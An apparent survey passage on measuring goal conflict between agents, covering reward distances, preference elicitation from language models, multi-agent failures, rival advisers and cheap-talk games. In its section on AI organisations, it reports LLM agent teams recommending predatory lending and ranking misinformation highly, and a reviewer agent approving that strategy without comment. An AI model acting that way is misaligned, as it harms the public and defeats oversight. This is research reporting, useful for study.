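Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC requires estimates of long-run returns, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. EPIC takes less computation but needs rewards for most conceivable steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. In a small example where the rewards differed only by shaping, EPIC removed the shaping completely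 when the sample included every step, but left large random errors when 77% of the steps were missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, relies more on steps that follow from those in the sample. It was more reliable in their experiments with sparse data, and it gives an upper limit on the loss but no lower limit.

All these distances require a reference reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them particularly for datasets that contain the true rewards, since they remove the need to train a policy.

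Even when a reference reward is available, EPIC distance from it may not predict performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods that repeatedly revise a reward function to improve a simulated robot's performance. If closeness to the benchmark's own reward helped, the correlation between EPIC distance and performance should have been strongly negative, but the rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another. EPIC's guarantee allows this, since a reward can be far from the reference and still train a good policy. The samples used to compute the distance also came only from competent policies, the kind of sample that made Mirage look harmless.

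Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case for future work, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it is difficult. Each agent in the game has exactly its principal's preferences, so the distance between them is 0, yet the principals lose 98% of the payoff range. The guarantees for EPIC and STARC concern one system in an environment with fixed rules. They apply to a single agent if the others keep to fixed policies, because the others are then part of its environment. They do not cover the loss when the others respond to that agent's behavior.

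## Where do the goals, weights and conflict values come from?

Every measure of conflict needs inputs. A payoff table needs utilities, and the population model needs goals, weights and conflict values. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to learn an agent's goals, and Sourbut and colleagues gave their simulated observer the utilities. Researchers can guess the inputs, derive them from a formal specification, infer them from behaviour or ask the agents. Even good answers from one agent don't show how strongly it feels compared with another.

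### Guessing

Guessing is quick, and Kierans and colleagues guessed the conflict values for the shopping app and the pedestrian's weights in the driving case. In the housing cooperative, 15 of the 45 pairs consist of a gardener and a playground supporter, so a guess that is off by 0.2 for the conflict value between their goals changes the misalignment score by 0.2 × 15/45, or 0.07. The same error for the playground and parking, which involve 6 pairs, changes it by 0.03. If all three conflict values could be wrong by up to 0.2, the score of 0.49 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.56.

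The square root in the formula magnifies errors in low weights. Underestimating a weight of 0.04 by 0.03 halves the contribution of every pair that includes the agent, while underestimating a weight of 0.84 by the same amount lowers it by less than 2%. Seven of the pedestrian's eight weights were 0.15 or less, so small errors in those weights could have had large effects.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose the cooperative can afford a mediator for only one dispute. If the other dispute scores 0.2, the guesses hardly matter. If it scores 0.45, the dispute over the plot is worse only if the conflict value between the garden and the playground is above 0.28, so someone should find out whether both would fit on the plot.

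A range of scores doesn't help if the list of goals is wrong. Kierans and colleagues discuss a person who wants to eat less sugar but also to enjoy a cookie. They suggest treating sugar and enjoyment as separate problem areas, so that the person has one goal in each. Someone still has to notice the mixed feelings before splitting the area, and the split changes the number of areas being averaged.

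### Deriving conflict from written goals

Software engineers often write down a system's goals before they build it, sometimes in a formal language that a computer can check. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, defined conflict between such goals using a boundary condition, a situation in which the system cannot meet all the goals but could meet the rest if any one were dropped. The condition must also be more than a restatement that the goals fail.

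The standard example is a pump in a mine. When the water is high, the pump should be on at the next moment to prevent flooding, but when methane is present, it should be off at the next moment to prevent an explosion. The controller can satisfy both goals until high water and methane occur together, a situation called a boundary condition.

How often the goals clash depends on the mine. If the water is high 10% of the time, methane is present 2% of the time and the two are independent, the goals clash 0.2% of the time. The same goals would clash more often in a wetter mine, or in one where methane tends to appear when the water is high.

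| Assumption about the mine | How often the goals clash |
|---|---|
| High water 10% of the time, methane 2%, never together | 0% |
| Same frequencies, independent | 0.2% |
| Same frequencies, methane only when the water is high | 2% |
| High water and methane each half the time, independent | 25% |

The conflict value also depends on the period it covers. If conditions were independent from hour to hour, a 0.2% chance of a clash each hour would become an 86% chance of at least one clash in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The pump's conflict value, expressed as a probability, could therefore be 0.002 or 0.86. Anyone using the population model has to specify the environment and the period as well as the goals.

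Engineers often don't know how common high water or methane will be. Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, try to do without this information by counting the possible runs of the system. A run is a sequence of states, each specifying whether the water is high, methane is present and the pump is on. They exclude runs that violate known facts, such as that the pump lowers the water within two steps. The likelihood of a conflict is the share of the remaining runs that reach the boundary condition for the first time at the last step.

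For high water with methane, the share is 22% in runs of one step, 2% in runs of ten and 0.1% in runs of twenty. (The 22% is 2 out of 9 states, but three yes-or-no facts allow only eight, so it should probably be 25%.) For a second, more complicated boundary condition, the share settles at 6.2%. Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that the second condition is more likely in the long term and that engineers should deal with it first.

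That conclusion doesn't follow. The share for high water with methane falls because the combination has usually occurred already. If all eight states were equally likely at every step, it would have occurred by the tenth step in 94% of runs. The 6.2% appears to include runs that had met the condition earlier. It cannot be a share of first occurrences, because a constant 6.2% at every step would add up to more than 100% within twenty steps. With equally likely states, high water and methane would coincide at 25% of steps, while the second condition would occur at about 8%.

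Counting also depends on assumptions about the environment. Before the known facts exclude any runs, giving every possible run equal weight amounts to assuming that methane is present half the time. This may be acceptable for deciding which conflicts to examine first, but it overstates the clash more than a hundredfold in the mine with the 10% and 2% figures.

The result also depends on which boundary condition the engineers count. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) points out that the same goals have several. One boundary condition for the mine pump holds if the water is high at the start and the pump is then off, or if methane is ever present and the pump is then on. It covers ordinary controller mistakes, so it is almost certain to occur in long random runs.

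Engineers usually resolve the mine pump conflict by rewriting one goal, so that the pump is required to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The written goals then no longer conflict when high water and methane occur together, but the mine can still flood. A conflict value based on a specification describes the written goals, which may differ from what the miners want. The method also requires goals to be written precisely, as they are for many software systems but for few residents of a cooperative.

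### Inferring goals from behaviour

When the goals aren't written down, an observer can try to infer them from the agents' behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's policy. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best action, or that it makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones.

People also make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both what the agent wants and how it turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second the planner and prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

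Suppose Bill always keeps his cap. At least four explanations fit this behavior, and they imply very different amounts of conflict with Rose, who has the same utilities as in the original game. The correlations weight the four outcomes equally.

| What Bill wants | How he chooses | Payoff correlation with Rose |
|---|---|---|
| Caps, as in the original game | Does what is best for him | −0.69 |
| Only to hold on to his own cap | Does what is best for him | −0.91 |
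| To have as few caps as possible (original utilities reversed) | Does what is worst for him | +0.69 |
| Nothing | Keeps his cap out of habit | Undefined |

Watching Bill for longer would not resolve the ambiguity about his reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. It could also lead to large losses. Whatever an assistant does on Bill's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits his behaviour.

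It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "Bill wants nothing and always keeps his cap" adds almost nothing to a description of his behaviour, while a realistic account has to describe his biases too. Reversing both his wants and his planner makes a realistic account only slightly longer. (Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program, so the argument requires a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.)

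In practice, nobody thinks that Bill is trying to get rid of his caps and failing every time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that this judgment comes from an assumption about Bill, not from his behaviour. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. An observer may reasonably use these assumptions but should state them, especially when the agent is an AI system whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

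In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play three games in which a player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, equality and an environmental benefit could favour different actions. The partner followed a fixed rule that the model knew, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the model expected its partner to do.

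They then estimated how much each model valued the four outcomes, together with five departures from ideal choice: imprecise decisions, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last action, and occasional random choices. A low contribution to a shared fund, for example, might mean that the model gave little weight to its partner's outcome or that it didn't look far enough ahead. Estimating the preferences and departures together allows for both explanations and shows how uncertain the preference estimates are.

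Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, which is good evidence that the estimates captured something general about the models. But a model with the opposite goals and a planner that favors actions that work against those goals would make the same choices in every game, so successful prediction cannot rule it out. Abels and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that a higher-valued action is at least as likely to be chosen as a lower-valued one, apart from any tendency to repeat or avoid the last action.

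### Asking people

The cooperative could ask residents what they want, how much they care and whether they could accept each other's plans. It would then not have to infer that someone wants vegetables from how often they look at the plot. Companies collect similar information by surveying employees and managers.

But residents may exaggerate if their answers affect the decision. The population model lets an agent give every problem area a weight of 1, so a resident who wants influence has no reason to give any area a lower weight. Asking residents to divide 100 points among the areas would prevent this but would bring back the fixed total that Kierans and colleagues dropped from their simulations.

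The form of the question can matter even when people answer honestly. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two ways of measuring attitudes to risk: asking people to choose between options and asking them to put a value on each. The two kinds of answer were highly correlated. If the underlying preferences are stable, valuations are also more precise, which favours asking residents for ratings as well as votes. According to the study, when preferences appear unstable in a test, the cause may be the test's other assumptions, such as how it models random error.

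### Asking language models

Researchers can ask language models thousands of questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers.

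Their method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities described the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences were circular, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

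Calculating a payoff correlation requires two agents' utilities for the same list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues compared models in a similar way and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. But similar answers don't always mean compatible goals. If two models both want to receive the only parrot, they give the same answer about what "you" receive but want different outcomes, so the list should specify who gets the parrot.

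A forced choice can also make indifference look like a preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check for this, which is that a model should choose A and B half the time each if they are labels for the same thing. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "equal preference" or "depends", but leaves those answers out when it ranks their values, so a ranking can rest on the few comparisons in which a model chose one option. Those answers are worth keeping because, in the population model, an agent that usually answers "equal" should probably have a low weight.

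A model's answers can change with details that seem irrelevant. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between premium and ordinary products after cues that suggested either pleasure or practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a pleasure cue. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase had the largest effect, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest. Utilities measured in one setting may therefore not apply in another. This doesn't show that models have no preferences, since people respond to such cues too.

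### Do models act on their answers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models' choices were coherent. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

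Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since the version written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The consequences did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence.

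Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a much closer match. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and, separately, to choose randomly between two of them for a user. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity, although its preferences should not have affected the choice. When it had a tool that reported the exact time, which it could have used to randomize, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often decided how the time would determine the choice after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

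Some of the ratings may have reflected a model's assessment of what was good for the user. Betley and colleagues found that stated preferences usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out. In an exploratory experiment, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

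Stated preferences plausibly matter more when the model directly chooses the outcome than when the outcome is a distant reward for good work. But even in the games that Abels and colleagues used, where models directly chose who got what, preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 choice tests did not consistently predict the models' choices. Estimates from another game predicted them better. Anyone scoring conflict between AI agents should therefore measure the agents' preferences in situations like those they will face, and check the results against choices that were not used to produce them.

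### Comparing strength of preference

Even if these methods worked perfectly and we knew how Bill and Rose would each choose between any two outcomes or gambles, we wouldn't know whether Bill wants Rose's cap more than she wants his, because utilities have no natural unit. This ambiguity matters for summed utilities and weighted misalignment scores, which require a common unit. Armstrong and Mindermann call it unproblematic, which is true when predicting one person's choices.

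Consistent choices don't show how strong an agent's preferences are. If Bill picks his favourite 90% of the time and Rose picks hers 70% of the time, Bill may care more or may be more careful. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Abels and colleagues set the total of the main preference weights to 1 because their data could not otherwise separate strong preferences from precise decisions. Their estimates therefore show a model's relative priorities but not the overall strength of its preferences.

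In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought they rested on value judgments, not science. If Robbins was right, a weighted misalignment score is partly an ethical statement about how much each agent's concerns should count.

John Harsanyi, another economist, thought that the comparisons could be largely factual. We make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and history. Because human minds work in broadly similar ways, we can make reasonable guesses about how strongly someone feels. The argument is persuasive for two residents of the same building but much weaker for a resident and an AI system, because it depends on the two being similar.

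Amartya Sen proposed a position between these two, in which we may be able to compare people roughly without knowing an exact exchange rate. If Ann stands to lose her home and Ben a parking space, Ann loses more at any plausible rate. But the answer may depend on the rate if Ann wants a garden and Ben wants a playground, and in that case we should say we don't know.

Others choose a scale by convention, such as giving everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. This treats people equally in one sense, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose Ann prefers a garden to a playground and Ben prefers the playground. With only these two options, each has a total utility of 1, so they tie. Now someone proposes a waste tip. Ben considers it as bad as the garden, but for Ann, the drop from the garden to the tip is ten times the drop from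 the garden to the playground. Ann's utility for the playground therefore rises from 0 to 0.9, while Ben's utilities for the garden and playground stay the same, so the playground now wins by 1.9 to 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Playground | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Waste tip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The playground now wins easily, although nobody wants the tip and neither resident has changed their mind about the other options.

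Researchers can also compare something observable instead of strength of feeling. Money is a common choice, but a rich resident may offer more for a parking space than a poor one can offer for a garden she wants badly. Farzulla bases weights on stakes, meaning how exposed each party is to a decision's consequences, and insists that researchers defend both their scale and their choice of whose stakes to count. For the cooperative's AI agents, researchers could count what the agents' principals stand to gain or lose from parking revenue, which avoids having to estimate how much a financial program cares. But if those principals are the residents themselves, this would count the same people twice.

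Axelrod's index and payoff correlation avoid the problem because they don't depend on the units of utility. They measure how far preferences are opposed, but not how much the dispute matters to each side. For a weighted score, Sen's approach would be to try a range of exchange rates. If the cooperative's three goals are mutually exclusive and every resident has a weight of 1, the misalignment score is 0.69 when the AI agents' weight is also 1, 0.51 when it is 0.25 and 0.33 when it is 0. Reducing how much the AI agents' concerns count compared with the residents' can therefore cut the score by more than half.

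## Does goal conflict explain how well a group performs?

Even an accurate conflict score helps to predict a group's performance only if groups with less conflict tend to do better. There is reason to doubt this, because perfectly faithful agents in the delegation games could still leave their principals with almost nothing. In experiments, teams of AI agents with a common goal have behaved worse than single agents, and in economic theory, advisers with opposed goals can serve a client well. Divergent goals do predict how much two people will tell each other, but only when one of them knows something the other doesn't.

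### Shared goals, worse conduct

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents with single agents running on the same model. Each team's members worked towards the same overall goal. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested.

Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minority communities. The teams consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, while the single agent had to imagine a similar discussion before writing. The other two tasks required software. One program recommends news articles, and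 false stories attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging them.

AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for "ethics", meaning adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Shen and colleagues evaluated the software by running it and counting views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

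With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on the consultancy tasks. They refused more often, and refusals earn high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. In the lending task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed responsible lending instead, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team recommended concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

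To check whether the AI graders had just rewarded cautious wording, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. A difference this large is unlikely to come from wording alone. However, only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the study doesn't show how well two people would have agreed.

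The gap depended on the model. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics (on a scale from 0 to 1) with Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model almost closed the gap on two kinds of task. On the third, single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse on business goals than its single agents, partly because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems.

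Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. When a manager divided up a task, constraints tended to disappear if nobody had written them into the smaller tasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored those concerns and left the objectors out of later emails. In one news team, an agent wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal, but another agent wrote a ranking formula that moved articles with high misinformation scores up the list. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

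The ethics score measures how far a team's work departs from the developer's standard, not how far its members' goals diverge. The population model would give the news team a misalignment score of 0 if both agents had the team's stated goal. Treating each agent's job as its goal, as with the two managers who had opposing headcount targets, would not produce a conflict either, because writing documentation and ranking articles are compatible jobs.

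Shen and colleagues state in their introduction that simple review by other agents fails to close the gap. The clearest evidence they describe is from the software teams, whose agents already had to approve each other's work. In one case, an agent asked for approval of a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the request without mentioning the inconsistency. Changing the consultancy's structure didn't help much either. The gap was similar across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, whether hierarchical, flat or connected at random.

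Those 90 organisations also provide the study's only test of divergent goals, because some included agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics. According to the appendix, the organisations that no other matched or beat on both business and ethics always consisted entirely of ordinary agents or entirely of agents encouraged to ignore ethics. The main text says only that this was often so. Organisations that mixed the two kinds of agent were less efficient, as one would expect if conflicting goals hinder performance. But the uniform organisations included both the most ethical and some of the least ethical. Agreement seems to have helped the agents achieve their goals, whatever they were, and a conflict score doesn't record those goals.

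### Failing at a common task

Shen's teams with Opus 4.1 at least served their clients' business goals, but many AI teams fail even at the task that all their members share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently", by pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the group. A measure of goal conflict can help predict only the competent failures.

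For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. These rates are out of date because the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Human experts studied 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure, and an AI annotator then labelled the full collection.

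| Category | Share of failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| "Inter-agent misalignment" | 32.4% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

The table puts a third of failures under "inter-agent misalignment", which Cemri and colleagues use to mean breakdowns in the flow of information. None of their 14 kinds of failure consists of agents pursuing opposed goals. The closest is withholding information, which accounts for less than 1% of failures. In their example, one agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which didn't request it. The logins kept failing, which didn't further either agent's goal.

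Changing how the agents were organised improved performance, even though their goals and the underlying model stayed the same. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, one agent sometimes ended discussions before the agent acting as chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say increased the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original objective increased it by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed after these changes.

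Agreement can even make a group perform worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that estimated probabilities and criticised each other's answers. In one case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The agents disagreed about facts, not goals, but a designer who wanted only to reduce disagreement would have seen this as an improvement.

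Designers gave the agents a common goal in almost all the teams that Shen and Cemri studied. Both studies therefore show how much can go wrong with little or no goal conflict, but not how much worse the teams would have done if the agents' goals had clashed.

### Rival advisers

Opposed goals can be good for someone outside the group. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs, and each patient is equally likely to need either one. The right drug is worth 0.4 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. Each drug's manufacturer offers an AI adviser that can tell which drug a patient needs. The advisers value the patient's health as the doctor does, but each also gains 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

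| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | A's adviser | B's adviser | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Drug A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Drug A | Drug B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Drug B | Drug A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drug B | Drug B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

Neither adviser is well aligned with the doctor, since each always prefers its own company's drug. But the average of their utilities is always 0.3 more than the doctor's utility, because the two biases cancel out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a similar medical example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* and prove that this is enough for competition between advisers to work. Their condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus or minus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility in every situation.

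In the simplest version of the game, each adviser commits to a way of giving advice, and the doctor then chooses the adviser whose advice is most useful. Suppose both advisers always recommend drug A. The doctor averages 0.2, A's adviser averages 0.8 and B's adviser averages 0.2. If B's adviser switched to honest advice, the doctor would choose that adviser, whose average would rise to 0.7. Once one adviser is honest, its rival can win the doctor back only by being just as honest, so the doctor gets 0.4, as much as from a perfectly aligned adviser.

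The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the user were doing much worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, honest advice would raise the weighted average of the advisers' utilities. At least one adviser would then gain by offering it, so this would not be an equilibrium. Because the average approximates the user's utility, the user can lose up to 2ε. With utilities between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 0.2. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults every adviser, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to the best action.

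Replacing B's adviser with a second copy of A's would remove both the conflict between the advisers and the doctor's protection. Each adviser would get 0.8 by always recommending drug A and 0.7 by being honest. The doctor's average could stay at 0.2, which is no better than guessing. Competition can't remove a bias that all the advisers share, such as a preference for prescribing some drug over prescribing none.

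Opposed interests also aren't enough if the advisers take no account of each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who thinks nobody else is advising the judge has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence attorney who thinks the same reveals just enough to get half the guilty acquitted along with all the innocent. The judge averages 1.67, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either adviser, although with the same goals she could have averaged 2 if the advisers had known about each other.

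Several experiments give evidence on how often the condition holds. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's. They then produced 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of the advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. With human film ratings as the target, the reduction was more than 70%. Weighted averages of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

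These results make the condition more plausible, but they report average error, whereas ε is the largest error in any situation. A combination that is usually close could still be far off in a rare case, and the guarantee would be weak if that case mattered to the outcome. Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small invented markets and one based on film ratings, with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theoretical bound, and a second adviser often helped considerably. None of these experiments had real AI companies or deployed models compete for a user, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes everyone can do demanding calculations.

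### A bias of fifty dollars

When an agent has only one adviser, a divergence between their goals predicts a worse result. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, which doesn't directly affect either one's payoff.

Suppose the housing cooperative's head gardener knows the right budget for the garden, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The treasurer wants to spend exactly the right amount. The gardener wants to spend $50 more, a bias of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they prefer.

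If the treasurer believed any figure the gardener named, the gardener would add $50. The treasurer would learn to subtract $50, the gardener would add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning. Vague messages can stay credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the gardener says one of three things:

| Message | Right budget | Treasurer spends |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | $0 to $133 | $67 |
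| "A fair amount" | $133 to $467 | $300 |
| "A lot" | $467 to $1,000 | $733 |

When the right budget is $133, the gardener would like $183, which is halfway between $67 and $300, so "a little" and "a fair amount" are equally attractive. At $467, "a fair amount" and the third message are equally attractive for the same reason. For these ties to occur at the boundaries, each range has to be $200 wider than the one before, which is four times the bias. Four ranges would need at least 0 + 200 + 400 + 600 = $1,200, which is more than the whole scale, so at most three messages are possible with a bias of $50.

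| Gardener's bias | Most messages possible | Reduction in the treasurer's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7 | 96% |
| $50 | 3 | 81% |
| $100 | 2 | 63% |
| $250 | 1 | 0% |

Here a small divergence in goals causes disproportionately large errors. With a bias of $50, the treasurer typically misses the right budget by about $126 (the root mean square). The gardener typically ends up $136 from her own preferred amount, but she would be only $50 away if she could commit to telling the truth.

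Still, the bias sets only an upper limit on what the gardener can convey. There is always another equilibrium in which the treasurer ignores her and she has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel's result that closer preferences help the receiver assumes that the two settle on the most informative equilibrium. (In 2021, Kono and Kandori, in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the proof that equilibria of this form exist, but the theorem itself stands.)

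In the laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), senders conveyed less information when their preferences differed more from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with participants in Taiwan, found the same, though behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler version of the game. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether people exaggerate in an artificial way when they can only choose a number to send. Participants who could write ordinary text still revealed more than predicted. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, payoffs predicted the direction of the effect better than they predicted how cooperative people would be.

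Some engineers expect the same limit to apply to AI agents. Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues argue in *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) that the alignment of operational goals, not the capacity of the link, determines how much the agents running a mobile network can credibly tell each other. They also describe a failure that can happen without dishonesty. After an outage, so many devices try to reconnect that ordinary data traffic collapses. One agent takes the low traffic to mean that the cell is idle and recommends switching off part of it. An agent responsible for saving energy does so, which turns temporary congestion into a real outage. The first agent's report was an honest mistake, so aligning its goals with the second agent's would not have corrected it.

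### Fighting when both would gain from a settlement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly. Opposed goals alone don't explain it. Suppose North and South dispute land worth 100 to each. North has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would keep all the land, and fighting would cost each side 10. The expected value of war is then 50 for North and 30 for South. Any division that gives North between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, even though one side can gain land only if the other loses it.

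One of Fearon's explanations is private information. Suppose South doesn't know whether North is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and considers the two equally likely. A strong North will accept no less than 70, while a weak North will accept 30. If South offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when North is weak and gets 10 from a war when North is strong, for an average of 40. South therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war half the time. A strong North can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak North would make the same announcement.

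Another explanation is that the sides can't commit to an agreement. Suppose both know that North's chance of winning is 60% now but will be 90% next year. By then, South would expect nothing from a war, so North could demand all the land. South can expect 30 by fighting today. Both would be better off than if they fought today if North took 65 and promised never to ask for more, but nothing would force North to keep the promise. Fearon also discussed prizes that can't be divided, which he thought less important because the sides can usually compensate each other.

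The two sides' interests in the land are equally opposed in all these cases, so a measure of how far they disagree about dividing it would give the same score each time. Yet the probability of war is 0% when both sides know the odds and the odds are stable, 50% when South is unsure of North's strength, and 100% when power is about to shift. This may be one reason why some highly polarised countries have stayed at peace.

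### How much can goals explain?

It may be impossible to say what share of a group's losses comes from conflicting goals and what share comes from missing information, limited capability or poor structure. In the garden budget example, the treasurer's typical miss of $126 falls to zero if the gardener loses her bias. It also falls to zero if she keeps her bias but the treasurer can look up the right budget himself. Each change removes the whole loss, so the bias and the private information would each account for 100% of it.

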